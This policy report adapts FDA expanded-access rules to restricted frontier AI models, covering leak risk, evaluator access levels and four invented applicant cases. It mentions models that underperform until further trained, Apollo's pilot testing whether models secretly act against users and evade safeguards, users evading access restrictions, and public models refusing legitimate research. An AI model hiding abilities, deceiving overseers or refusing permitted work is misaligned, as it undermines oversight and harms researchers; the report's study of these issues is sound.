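Expanded access endangers a drug trial mainly by drawing away recruits, because a patient who takes the drug outside the trial is no longer available to it. This is hardly a problem for AI, since a developer can run copies of one model for customers and evaluators at the same time. Other resources can still run short.

Computing power is limited, like the supply of a scarce drug. An evaluator may need thousands of runs to measure how often a model succeeds at a difficult task, and those runs use the same chips as customers' work. Staff time is also limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that outside evaluations can strain a developer's staff, who must set up and supervise secure access. If the same people also check applicants for early access, a rush of applications could delay evaluations.

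Evaluators are also scarce, and some work for more than one developer. The nonprofit METR has placed staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A hurried review of one company's model could take time from a review of another's. The FDA's practical reasons for not considering effects on rival drugs apply less strongly here, because an evaluator can say how much capacity it has without revealing either developer's plans.

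Leaked test material would be a more serious problem. An approved user might post test questions online, or a developer might train a later model on sessions that contain them. The new model could then answer them from memory and seem more dangerous than it is. If the leak revealed the attacks that evaluators use against safeguards, the developer could block only those attacks, and the safeguards would seem stronger than they are. The second error is worse because it could lead to a release that should not have happened.

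Early access could also reduce a developer's incentive to finish the safeguards. In 2009 the FDA thought companies were unlikely to let expanded access slow their trials, because any delay would postpone sales. An AI developer already earns money from its restricted model, so it has less to lose by waiting. But the general market is much larger, and Anthropic released a public model of the same class less than three months after its restricted one. Early access does not seem to have removed the incentive in that case.

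Most approvals pose so little risk of interfering with evaluations that a reviewer need not assess it each time. A developer could instead reserve computing power and staff for evaluators, keep their test material out of its training data, and pause new admissions if it could not give evaluators what it had promised.

### What early access could teach

Real use can produce evidence that laboratory tests miss. Vetted users bring unfamiliar software and unusual requests, and records of their use can show where safeguards block honest work. But because they are mostly honest, even a year without misuse would be weak evidence of what criminals would do with a public version.

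The records also lack a comparison group. If firms with a restricted model repair many flaws, they would have made some of those repairs with a public model. The plasma programme had no comparison group either, but a developer could form one more easily because it often has more qualified applicants than places.

Suppose 200 firms qualify and the developer can support only 100. It could choose 100 by lottery and compare the two groups after three months. If the firms with the restricted model fixed an average of 40 serious flaws each, and those with the public model fixed 30, access would have added an average of ten fixes per firm. Without the second group, the developer might have credited access with all 40 fixes. The other firms could get access after the comparison, so the lottery would delay them no longer than the shortage of places already did.

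A hospital under attack should not have its access decided at random. The developer could admit urgent cases directly and randomise the rest, as in the second tecovirimat trial. The comparison would measure only the benefit of access, because serious misuse is too rare to show up among 200 firms.

### Outside evaluators as investigators

An outside evaluator has roughly the same role as an investigator in a drug trial, who cannot produce a reliable result with too little access to patients or records. *Expanding External Access*, published in January 2026, sets out what evaluators of dangerous capabilities may need. It distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time, then combines them into three levels.

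| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": send requests and read the answers, including from versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training, the developer's statements about its own tests, and details of safeguards | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": also train the model further and see the probabilities behind its word choices | The developer's testing methods in detail | Large jumps in ability |
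| AL3 | "White-box": also examine and alter the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and details of the training data | Cases where release depends on the results |

Evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability if they can train the model further as well as send it requests. A model may refuse a task or do it badly, but do it well after a little more training. An evaluator who can only send requests might then wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

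Evaluators also need time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find obvious problems using existing tests, but they have little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The American government's 30-day review includes about 21 business days, so a 20-day outside evaluation could just fit in the same period.

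Access also creates risks. Evaluators may discover ways around safeguards that criminals could use, or learn commercial secrets that reach a rival through their later work. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards, so evaluators need vetting too. The taxonomy suggests controls such as temporary accounts, activity records and tools that let evaluators study a model's internal workings without copying its weights.

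By the taxonomy's criteria, a test that decides whether a restricted model is released to the public would need AL3. As of January 2026, though, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model. The taxonomy describes AL2 as clearly within developers' reach. Until developers offer more access, a finding that a model is safe enough to release will deserve less confidence than the release decision requires.

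### Embedded evaluators and Apollo's complaint

In autumn 2026 the two largest developers of restricted models began letting evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

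In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the scope of Apollo's work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the four-month pilot examines whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against users and whether safeguards would detect this. Apollo had planned to send six researchers. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training", which Apollo considers too narrow for a credible embedded assessment.

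OpenAI says the pilot gives Apollo access to models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI describes the kinds of access it provides, while Apollo objects to how much of the training that access covers. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce said its own pilot did not meet that standard either, which makes Apollo's complaint more credible.

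A narrow assignment can still be worthwhile, because if Apollo found deception in one part of a model's training, that would matter whatever happened in the rest. But a clean result would not rule out a problem elsewhere, so OpenAI could not fairly cite it as evidence that the whole model was safe. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

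Drug companies have less freedom to change a study's terms on their own. According to GAO, a company may begin testing under an amended plan only after it has sent the changes to the FDA and an ethics board has approved them. An AI developer and its evaluator could publish the planned scope before work starts, then record any later changes and the reasons for them. Apollo can already describe its constraints publicly, but readers could judge those statements more easily if they could see the original plan.

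Redactions need a similar check. The FDA can see trial results that the public cannot, so a company can keep them confidential without weakening the review. A government body with suitable clearance could also read an evaluator's full report, including anything the developer removed from the public version.

### Whether developers should have to reach a decision

Since 1987, the FDA has allowed widespread expanded access only if the company is actively pursuing approval. Another rule forbids a company from unduly prolonging a study once it seems to have enough data to apply for approval. Without such rules, a company could keep supplying an unproven drug to thousands of people without ever finding out whether it worked.

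Similarly, if a developer never has to decide whether to release a restricted model more widely, a temporary exception can become a lasting privilege for the first organisations to get access. Smaller hospitals and software maintainers would still lack access, even if better safeguards had made a public version reasonable.

Copying the FDA's rule exactly would be a mistake. The developer usually decides whether a model is ready, so if it had a duty to pursue release, it could comply by lowering its standards. Some versions should also stay restricted, because a model that writes working attacks on power grids may always be too dangerous for the general public, however useful it is to the engineers who protect those grids.

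The FDA can allow a smaller group of patients to receive a drug that nobody is developing, for instance because the disease is too rare for a trial. The sponsor must explain why it can't develop the drug and what would have to change before it could. An AI developer could give a similar explanation for a model it doesn't plan to release.

Developers that widely share a restricted model should therefore have to decide whether to release a version with adequate safeguards, keep the model restricted and explain why, or withdraw it. Before expanding access, a developer could publish the tests it plans to complete and a date for announcing its decision. Six months would be a reasonable limit for the first decision, since developers replace their models so quickly.

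A developer that misses the date should stop admitting new users until it announces a decision. Existing users could keep their access unless the tests have revealed a danger, because cutting them off would punish defenders for the developer's delay. If evaluators are late because the developer did not give them the agreed access, the deadline should not move.

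## Requests from one person, an institution or a large group

Under expanded access, the FDA asks for more evidence about a drug when more patients would receive it. AI developers seem to do the opposite, since they let organisations use more dangerous capabilities than individuals can. The difference mostly makes sense, but it puts independent researchers at a disadvantage similar to the one the FDA has been trying to reduce since 2009.

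### The FDA's three sizes of request

Every request must meet the general conditions, plus others that the eCFR lists for each group size. The waiting times in the table come from guidance that the FDA revised in April 2026.

| | Individual patient | Intermediate-size group | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra evidence | The doctor's judgement that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease | Enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about the same size, and early signs that the drug works or a plausible way it could | For a serious disease, normally Phase 3 results or compelling Phase 2 results; for an immediately life-threatening one, a reasonable basis to think the drug may help without unreasonable risk |
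| Who applies | Usually the patient's doctor | Usually the manufacturer | Usually the manufacturer, which must be pursuing approval |
| Main safeguards | Normally one course of treatment; a written summary afterwards; one ethics-board member may do the review | Review by the full ethics board; a yearly FDA decision on whether to continue; the sponsor monitors the doctors | Review by the full ethics board; the sponsor monitors the doctors; controlled trials under way or complete |
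| Wait after filing | Up to 30 days for a new IND; none under an existing IND | Up to 30 days for a new IND; none under an existing IND | Up to 30 days in either case |

The FDA separates intermediate-size groups from widespread use by the drug's stage of development as well as the number of patients, with no fixed cutoff. If nobody is developing the drug for the disease in question, a group of any size must use the intermediate route. Once the trials are complete and patients only need the drug until it goes on sale, the FDA generally treats access as widespread, even for a small group.

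The FDA requires more evidence when more patients will receive a drug, because a mistake would harm more people. Suppose a drug has an undiscovered side effect that kills one patient in 100. A Phase 1 trial of 80 people would have a 45% chance of finishing without such a death. If doctors then gave the drug to one patient, the expected number of deaths would be 0.01, compared with 0.5 for 50 patients and 50 for 5,000.

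A large group is not in itself a reason to refuse, because a good drug's benefits also grow with the number of patients. But a trial costs about the same whether one patient or 5,000 are waiting for its result, so it is worth learning more before treating the larger group. The FDA accepts weaker evidence for people who are close to death because they may die before better evidence is available.

### Merging similar requests

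When the FDA receives a significant number of similar individual requests, it may ask the drug's sponsor to replace them with one plan for a group. The plan sets out which patients qualify, so a new patient's doctor can join it instead of making a separate case to the agency. According to the FDA, merging requests reduces paperwork and simplifies ethics review, and two patients may be enough for a group plan. The agency cannot require such a plan, because companies supply the drug voluntarily.

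If the group keeps growing and the evidence is strong enough, the sponsor can move patients to the route for widespread use. Patients stay on the old plan until they transfer, so their treatment isn't interrupted.

An AI developer could merge requests in a similar way. If 40 hospitals separately asked for help with the same malicious program, the developer could publish one set of conditions and give access to any hospital that met them. Decisions would be faster and more consistent, but there would still be 40 accounts that someone could steal.

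### Emergency requests by telephone

The FDA accepts a doctor's request by telephone, at any hour, only if the patient needs treatment within a few hours or before the next business day. An official may authorise treatment during the call, and the doctor must then send the full written application within 15 working days. A drug that slows a chronic disease generally doesn't qualify, however serious the disease is.

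FDA's *Emergency Investigational New Drug Application Process During and After Normal Working Hours* (2017), a staff manual since revised, describes how officials handle phone requests for emergency use of an investigational drug. They check whether the manufacturer has agreed to supply the drug, and if it hasn't, they tell the doctor to get that agreement and call again. They also record the doctor's qualifications, the patient's history, the reason for not using an available treatment and the plan for monitoring. If someone calls on the doctor's behalf, they ask about the caller's relationship to the doctor.

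For some requests, the FDA's medical reviewers have set criteria in advance, so the staff who answer the telephone can authorise treatment. For other requests, the staff contact a reviewer, who may be on call at home. Requests that turn out not to be emergencies go through the ordinary route.

Each emergency authorisation covers one patient, so a company that wants to treat five must make five submissions. If it expects to treat more, the FDA may ask for a group plan. A hospital's later emergency uses of the same drug normally need ethics approval first, though the FDA won't refuse a use because there isn't time to get that approval. These limits make it harder to use emergencies as a routine way to avoid review.

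### How many requests the FDA allows

FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* gives figures for fiscal years 2019 to 2023. The table combines the figures from the agency's centres for drugs and for biological products. It includes requests filed under an existing IND, so its totals for individual patients are slightly higher than the 17,964 mentioned earlier.

| Type of request | Received, 2023 | Allowed, 2023 | Received, 2019–2023 | Allowed, 2019–2023 |
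|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, non-emergency | 1,549 | 1,521 | 6,460 | 6,339 (98%) |
| Individual, emergency | 793 | 793 | 11,969 | 11,928 (99.7%) |
| Intermediate-size group | 41 | 35 | 237 | 210 (89%) |
| Widespread use | 15 | 13 | 113 | 103 (91%) |

The FDA turned down a larger share of group requests, as one would expect if it requires more of them, but there were few such requests and the data do not include its reasons. More than half of the emergency requests (6,292) went to the biological-products centre in fiscal year 2020, probably mostly for Covid-19 plasma.

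About 98% of all requests were for one patient, but these requests don't necessarily account for most patients, because a single group request can cover thousands of people. The national plasma programme alone treated about five times as many patients as there were individual requests in all five years.

### Why AI programmes reverse the order

The three sizes of request correspond roughly to one researcher, a laboratory or company, and a whole sector such as hospitals. Under the FDA's rules, a single patient can receive a drug that is too poorly tested for widespread use. By contrast, OpenAI gives a single researcher less access than it gives an organisation. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue but not Daybreak Red, although a few may have Red as an exception.

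Anthropic also keeps its higher tiers for organisations, but it allows each organisation fewer users in the highest tier than in the tier below. This is closer to the FDA's approach, because fewer people within an organisation get access as the danger rises.

The order differs because a drug's harm grows with the number of patients, while a model can do most of its damage after a single leak, in which someone the developer never approved gains access to it. The chance of a leak depends less on how many people benefit from the model than on how many people or organisations control their own access to it and how well each protects that access.

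### Counting the holders

Suppose each holder of access has a 0.1% chance of a leak in a year, and leaks happen independently. The chance of at least one leak among n holders is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 18% if 200 researchers each have their own access, and 1% if the same 200 people work through ten institutions, which count as ten holders.

That comparison generously assumes that an institution with 20 users is as secure as one person working alone. The table shows how the comparison changes under different assumptions about security.

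| Who holds access for the 200 people | Yearly chance of a leak per holder | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 200 individuals | 0.1% | 18% |
| Ten institutions, each as secure as one individual | 0.1% | 1% |
| Ten institutions whose controls halve the risk from each user | About 1% | 10% |
| Ten institutions where each user adds as much risk as an individual would | About 2% | 18% |
| Ten careless institutions | 5% | 40% |

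Institutions reduce the risk only if each one is less than about 20 times as likely to leak as an individual. Many can probably meet that condition, because an organisation can control its employees' devices and remove access when someone leaves. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that requests come from an approved list of network addresses, which is easier to arrange for an office than for a researcher who travels. But a careful individual with a hardware security key may be safer than a large company with many contractors, and the reported leak of Mythos Preview came through a supplier.

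Leaks are not independent either. Suppose all the holders use the same sign-in company, which has a 1% yearly chance of a breach that exposes their accounts. The risk for the ten institutions doubles to 2%, while the risk for the 200 individuals rises from 18% to 19%. Giving access to fewer holders therefore reduces the risk less when they share a weakness.

The size of a leak also matters. A thief who steals an institution's account may get a higher tier of access and can hide among 20 people's ordinary requests. An individual's account should be easier to watch because it has one user and one stated project. The developer can end either leak by closing the account, and a leak that lasts an hour is much less serious than one that lasts two weeks.

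Despite these doubts, the calculation shows a weakness in judging requests one at a time. A 0.1% risk might pass the test for a single request, but a developer that approved 200 such requests would have accepted an 18% chance of a leak without anyone having decided to take that risk. To keep the total below 5%, it could have no more than 51 holders. The FDA faces a similar problem with rare diseases, where even a series of individual requests can take too many patients away from a trial.

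A leak is much more likely when a whole sector has access. If 5,000 hospitals each held the model, the chance of at least one leak would exceed 99%. A developer should therefore offer a model to an entire sector only if a leak would be tolerable, so the safeguards would have to be nearly good enough for public release. For a more dangerous model, a few specialist firms could do the work for the hospitals.

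### Who loses when institutions come first

Favouring institutions excludes some capable people. An independent security researcher may have found more serious flaws than the staff of an approved company, but cannot apply for Daybreak Red. A small laboratory may not be able to afford the staff and equipment that make an institution safer than an individual.

The FDA's experience suggests that such gaps persist even when the rules let everyone apply. Any licensed doctor can request a drug for a patient, and the agency created a service, Project Facilitate, to guide doctors through the process for cancer drugs. Yet FDA application data show that academic medical centres still submit the vast majority of requests to its cancer programme. The high approval rate hides this problem. Critics cited in Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs* say that barriers stop vast numbers of patients from making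 a request.

Commenters on the 2009 rule had predicted some of this. One warned the FDA that not every doctor would have the time or inclination to learn the procedures. Another wanted outreach to African-American women, who were less likely than white women to survive cancer. Publishing an AI programme's criteria would help applicants who already know it exists, but a developer would also have to look for qualified people beyond its existing contacts.

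Foreign researchers, including those in allied countries, can also lose access to a model overnight, as the US directive of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. It is the main example of exclusion in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel asks who decides the access tiers, by which public criteria, and how excluded people can challenge the result.

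OpenAI accepts biodefence applications from anywhere, and Anthropic was widening access to Mythos in the same month as the directive. Hurel's claim that gatekeeping leaves out every country except the United States is therefore too strong as a description of the developers' own programmes. But access that another government can end without notice is a poor basis for a hospital's security plans.

A developer may have good reasons to be more careful with some foreign applicants, because it may be unable to check their documents and a court may be unable to punish misuse. But those problems vary greatly between countries and people, and nationality is a poor predictor of how well someone protects an account. RUSI also warns that exclusion will push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models. If it does, the developer will lose the ability to monitor those users, and refusing them will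 protect fewer people than the developer expected.

The leak calculation can justify reserving a few very dangerous models for well-secured institutions. It is a much weaker reason to exclude individuals from lower tiers, where a leak would add little to what criminals can already do.

### Hosted facilities and sponsoring institutions

An independent researcher can use a restricted model without becoming a separate holder. A university or government laboratory could run a hosted facility, a secure computer system where approved visitors use the model and staff check what the visitors take away. If 200 researchers worked through ten facilities, there would be ten holders instead of 200. Facilities abroad could serve researchers whose documents an American company would struggle to check.

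A facility would suit a biologist analysing stored data better than an engineer who has to test a live network. Checking outputs takes time, and staff might not recognise a dangerous one. The facility would also be an attractive target, so it would need better security than the accounts it replaced. RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce has been developing a matrix of access levels and risks, with matching security controls. That work is mainly for outside evaluators, but a hosted facility could adopt many of the controls.

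Alternatively, an established institution could sponsor an outside researcher by providing a managed computer and account and taking responsibility for the work. Expanded access offers a partial precedent, because patients don't have to be treated at a large research hospital to get the required ethics review. A doctor whose hospital has no ethics board can use an independent one, and a manufacturer running a group programme can arrange for one board to cover all the doctors taking part.

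Sponsorship would be difficult under OpenAI's present rules because approved organisations may not extend Daybreak to external users. OpenAI could allow named guests it had vetted itself. Sponsors would also have little reason to accept a stranger, since they would be blamed for any misuse and gain little from the work. They would probably choose people they already knew, which would recreate the old inequality. Developers could pay sponsors for each place and reserve some places for applicants with no connection to the institution.

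### An emergency route for a live intrusion

Suppose a hospital discovers attackers in its network at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Its engineers want a restricted model to analyse the malware and identify the machines it has reached. The need easily meets the FDA's standard for an emergency, because the hospital could lose patient records by waiting until Monday. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier would be too slow.

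A developer could copy the FDA's round-the-clock telephone line and the criteria that reviewers set in advance, but it should not trust callers as the FDA does, because an impostor could gain a tool for attacking thousands of people. Someone who deceived the FDA would usually gain one course of an unproven drug, and only after persuading the manufacturer too.

A hospital's ordinary means of identification are also least reliable during an intrusion. The attackers may control its email and read its staff's messages. They could even apply in the hospital's name. The developer would then find convincing evidence of a real emergency, because the attackers had caused it, but that evidence would not show who had applied.

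The developer should call the hospital back on a number it obtained before the incident, and ask someone outside the hospital, such as a national cyber agency, to confirm the request. If the developer can't reach anyone, an approved security firm could use the model on the hospital's behalf. The hospital would get help quickly without anyone new being given access.

Such checks will sometimes fail. If two impostors call in a year and the checks have a 90% chance of stopping each one, there is a 19% chance that at least one gets through, slightly more than the risk from 200 separate holders in the earlier example. Emergency access should therefore cover only defensive work on one network, be monitored by staff in real time, and end after perhaps 72 hours.

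The FDA's 15 working days for paperwork would be too long, since access would end more than two weeks before the developer saw the full application. The hospital could send a short written account within 24 hours and a full one before any extension. A hospital that expects to need the model again should apply for ordinary access afterwards.

### An emergency route for an outbreak

In an outbreak, the need may be just as serious, but it less often requires an answer within hours. Suppose a public-health laboratory has sequenced an unfamiliar virus and wants a restricted model to help design a diagnostic test. Making and checking the test will take days, so waiting until the next morning for a decision might do little harm. By the FDA's standard, many such requests would belong in a fast version of the ordinary route. A doctor who needs help choosing a treatment for a patient who may die overnight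 has a stronger claim to an immediate answer.

An impostor could exploit an outbreak more easily than an intrusion, because outbreaks are public and their details are in the news. A real laboratory and someone who wanted to make the virus spread faster could both plausibly ask how it spreads. The potential harm is also greater than with an intrusion, so urgency is a weaker reason to skip checks. Emergency access should cover diagnosis and treatment but not changes to the virus, and any request beyond that should go to a full review, even if the caller is genuine.

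Developers could do most of the vetting before an outbreak starts. Public-health laboratories could register in advance and name two people who must both confirm any request. The laboratories' accounts would stay off until both had confirmed a request, so they would add little to the risk of a leak between outbreaks. If several laboratories asked for the same help, the developer could merge their requests into one plan for the outbreak, with a single list of permitted work and one closing date for all the accounts.

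## A revised test applied to four requests

A reviewer could judge a request for access to a restricted model by six conditions adapted from the FDA's. The conditions are original to this report, and no developer uses them. An applicant must meet all six.

| Condition | Who decides | On what evidence | Compared with the FDA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named need: a specific problem that the model would help to solve | An expert outside the applicant's team and the developer | A description of the task, the systems or organisms involved, and who would benefit | Altered: the problem may endanger other people, not the applicant |
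| No adequate lower tier: no public model, other tool, lower tier or existing account would do | The same expert, using trials the developer runs | Logs of refusals or failures; side-by-side trials for the most dangerous capabilities | Kept: combines the FDA's conditions on alternatives and on other routes to the drug |
| Expected public benefit above third-party risk | The developer for low tiers; a panel with public members for the highest | The highest chance of misuse that would still justify access, and the controls that keep the real chance below it | Altered: the FDA's two conditions on risk concern the patient |
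| No harm to evaluations | The developer, after consulting the model's evaluators | Capacity reserved for evaluators; the applicant's plans for publication | Altered: protects tests of models instead of drug trials |
| Security matched to the tier | The developer, with outside spot checks | Proof of controls on sign-in, devices and staff | Added |
| Time limit with a closing report | The developer sets the date; the applicant writes the report | A project plan before access; results, incidents and a list of saved outputs after it | Altered: the applicant must accept both before getting access |

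When an applicant names a specific need, the developer can compare it with what they actually do. In 2026 Anthropic blocked several users whose work looked close to bioweapons research. Tom's Guide reported that they had evaded geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, although Anthropic does not know whether they meant any harm. A dishonest applicant could still name a plausible project, but would then have to keep every request consistent with it.

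Only public benefit can offset risk to third parties. A testing firm could therefore cite its help in repairing flaws, but not the fees it earned. Otherwise, an applicant could use its own profits to justify endangering strangers.

For the security condition, developers could start from the controls Anthropic sets for each tier. Organisations with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds further controls, including limits on outgoing network connections, and Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require sign-in methods that resist phishing. But organisations only attest that they follow these controls, so spot checks would make the condition more reliable.

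The time limit and report follow the FDA's rule for individual patients. The AI company Thinking Machines has a similar programme, *Safety Research Grants*, which gives safety researchers model access for up to six months, with scheduled check-ins. A closing report should cover whether a lower tier would have been enough, which could help the next reviewer. Reports from unusual users may be the most useful. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Reporting Requirements for Single-Patient EA* makes a similar point about patients from groups that a drug's trials left out.

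If an applicant fails any of the six conditions, the reviewer should check whether a narrower form of access would meet them all.

### Two published schemes for sorting access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts AI systems first and users second. It rates a system on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it is used in, and its declared purpose and safety record. Each rating points to one of three tiers, and the system goes into the highest:

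- Tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

Suppose a company offers a tutoring program for schools. Its purpose would put it in Tier 1 and its capability in Tier 2, but its ability to buy services and start other AI agents by itself would put it in Tier 3. The program belongs in Tier 3, because a harmless purpose cannot lower the tier that the other ratings require.

This rule is cautious and simple, but it would not help a reviewer choose between applicants for the same model. Frontier models are in Tier 3, which is for vetted organisations and purposes. MAIAM lists legitimate need among the grounds for access, but does not explain how much need is enough, when one user's access should end, or what someone without an organisation should do. It does treat access for auditors and safeguard testers as a separate class, available in Tiers 2 and 3.

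MAIAM has a better answer to who should decide. It recommends that an independent body certify the tiers, because developers can assign their own tiers quickly but nobody verifies their work. The revised test leaves more decisions to developers, so it would be more credible if an independent body audited those decisions.

The other scheme, the Access Assessment Matrix, is from 2024, before the present access programmes existed. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) described developers' access decisions as "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". OpenAI's safety framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining who they were.

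Their matrix pairs styles of access, such as chat, fine-tuning and downloading the weights, with groups of users, such as research organisations, evaluators, governments and the public. A developer would assess the risks and benefits of each combination and commit in advance to when it would grant or withdraw that kind of access.

A model can be safe for a group to chat with but dangerous for the same group to retrain. The matrix accounts for this difference, which MAIAM's tiers mostly leave out. But it sorts people by group, so two virologists at the same university would get the same answer even if one of them could do the work with a public model. The revised test starts with the individual request, so it takes more work to apply.

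### Reading the FDA's conditions literally

Under a literal reading of the FDA's conditions, the applicant is the patient and the restricted model is the drug. The applicant must then personally be in serious danger, and only benefits and risks to the applicant count. The FDA probably wouldn't read its rule so narrowly outside medicine, but the literal reading shows which parts of the rule fail when applied to AI models.

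The four requests below, including their figures and trial results, are invented.

### A virologist designing a vaccine

A university virologist is designing a protein-based vaccine against a mosquito-borne virus that kills 3,000 people a year. The public model she uses routes her questions to a weaker model. Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 still did this for virology. In a trial on five sets of designs that her laboratory had already tested, the weaker model picked the best design in one set and the restricted model in four. She asks for fewer refusals across all of biology.

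The vaccine researcher fails the literal test because she does not have the disease. Her own problem is a delayed project, and the vaccine would benefit future patients, whom the literal test does not cover.

The revised test does include those patients, so the result depends on whether the public benefit exceeds the third-party risk. If the vaccine would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, and access has a 1% chance of making it available six months sooner, the expected benefit is ten lives saved.

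| Tier | Deaths from the worst plausible misuse | Access is justified if the chance of that misuse is below |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced refusals on all biology | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Reduced refusals on vaccine proteins only | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Nobody could show that the chance is below 1 in 100,000. A well-run university could plausibly keep it below 1 in 1,000, because even a stolen account would seldom lead to deaths. So she passes only for the narrower tier.

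The same virologist might fail the test if the vaccine were live. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen itself, as Anthropic points out, so a model in a tier for that work would have to answer more dangerous questions.

OpenAI already has a programme for this kind of applicant. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists vaccine development among its approved uses. Applicants must have a verifiable affiliation and a purpose that fits their institution's mission. The institution must name someone to oversee access and report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. These are sensible controls for the virologist, but under the published requirements, applicants do not have to show that a public model would be inadequate.

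### An independent security researcher

A researcher with no employer has found what looks like a serious flaw in a free program that thousands of websites use to resize images. He is credited with discovering five earlier flaws. He asks for access to the tier that covers exploit development so he can build a complete attack and show the program's maintainers how serious the flaw is.

He fails the literal test because he is in no danger himself. He also fails the revised test, because of its condition on lower tiers, and gets the defensive tier instead. In a trial on his five earlier flaws, that tier confirmed all five and explained each well enough for a maintainer to repair it. A complete attack might earn him a larger reward from a company that pays for such reports, but that is a private gain.

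OpenAI and Anthropic would also offer him only a defensive tier, but their reason would be that he is an individual, whatever the evidence. Under the revised test, he could apply again if the facts changed. He would meet the condition on lower tiers if the maintainers refused to act without a working attack and the defensive tier would not help him build one.

The main concern would then be the security of his laptop. He could address it by working through a hosted facility or a sponsor, so his lack of an employer would not by itself rule out access.

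### A foreign hospital network under attack

Attackers have locked the records of two of the twelve hospitals in a foreign network, and they still have access to the network's systems. The network's engineers ask for their own account with a restricted model to analyse the malware and find the machines it has reached. Public models have refused parts of the work, and no approved security firm can start for three days.

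The network passes the literal test easily. The danger is immediate, no alternative is available in time, and the model poses almost no risk to the hospitals that would use it. Giving them access would not disrupt any evaluation.

It fails the revised test on security. The attackers control an administrator's account and can see what staff do on their computers, so they could soon use the restricted model themselves.

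The network can still get most of the help it asked for. The hospital could send a copy of the malicious program from a clean computer to the developer, whose staff could analyze it with the model and return their findings through the national cyber agency. An approved firm could take over after three days.

None of the six conditions concerns nationality, but governments and developers sometimes make it decisive. The June 2026 exception for Mythos 5 covered only US organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and it can't approve applicants in the excluded regions under its current identity checks and eligibility rules. Anthropic, however, extended Project Glasswing to organisations in more than fifteen countries. A reviewer applying the revised test could not overrule a government ban, so a foreign hospital should find out before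 an attack whether it would be eligible.

Cost may be less of an obstacle. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations and nonprofits to apply for subsidised access, though it does not guarantee the subsidy or the access.

### A safety researcher studying misuse

A university researcher wants to know whether AI makes computer crime easier for people with little skill. She plans to have volunteers attempt 50 attacks on a practice network, some with help from a restricted model and some without. She asks for the model to refuse less often, because she would learn little about what it can do if it refused every task. She intends to publish every question and answer.

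Her project's main purpose is research rather than treatment, so expanded access would not cover it. If a reviewer applied the literal test anyway, she would fail because she faces no danger.

The researcher meets most of the revised conditions. No other model can replace the one she is studying, and the public would benefit from knowing which abilities most need safeguards. The practice network is isolated, so the experiment itself endangers few people. The problem is her plan to publish everything, which could spoil her questions for other evaluators and give criminals the answers.

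Her case therefore depends on the condition on evaluations. She passes if she agrees to publish her methods and scores but share the questions and answers only with vetted evaluators. Other scientists would find her work harder to check, though an evaluator could repeat the experiment and publish the result.

Current programmes don't suit her well. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave outside safety researchers $1,000 in credits, sometimes more, but still applied its standard usage policies. Credits would pay for her experiment but wouldn't reduce the refusals that block it.

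Other safety researchers have had similar trouble. Safety experts were among those who objected to Fable 5's limits on AI research in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from that month, said its author had not seen outside safety researchers complain that refusals blocked their work, but people soon did so in the replies. One called cyber safeguards "a huge issue for our control work", meaning research on how to stop an untrusted AI from causing harm. Another knew of the cyber programmes but could not recall any that reduced the safeguards on AI research.

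Large evaluators can negotiate better terms. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards to test, according to the same discussion. A lone academic is less likely to get such an agreement, but a published test would at least let her apply for one.

### The access each applicant would get

The four verdicts lead to different tiers, durations and controls. All four applicants would also have to file a closing report.

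| Applicant | Tier | Duration | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Reduced refusals on vaccine proteins; help with growing or altering viruses stays blocked | Six months, with a new trial of public models after three | A named overseer at the university; notice of suspected misuse within 24 hours |
| Independent researcher | Defensive tier | Three months, renewable | A hardware security key; work only on programs he has listed; findings go to maintainers first |
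| Hospital network | No account; the developer's staff use the model for it | Three days, until an approved firm takes over | Identity confirmed by the national cyber agency; a clean computer for sending files |
| Safety researcher | Reduced refusals on computer attacks only | Six months, with monthly check-ins | A hosted facility; tasks fixed in advance; answers stay in the facility |

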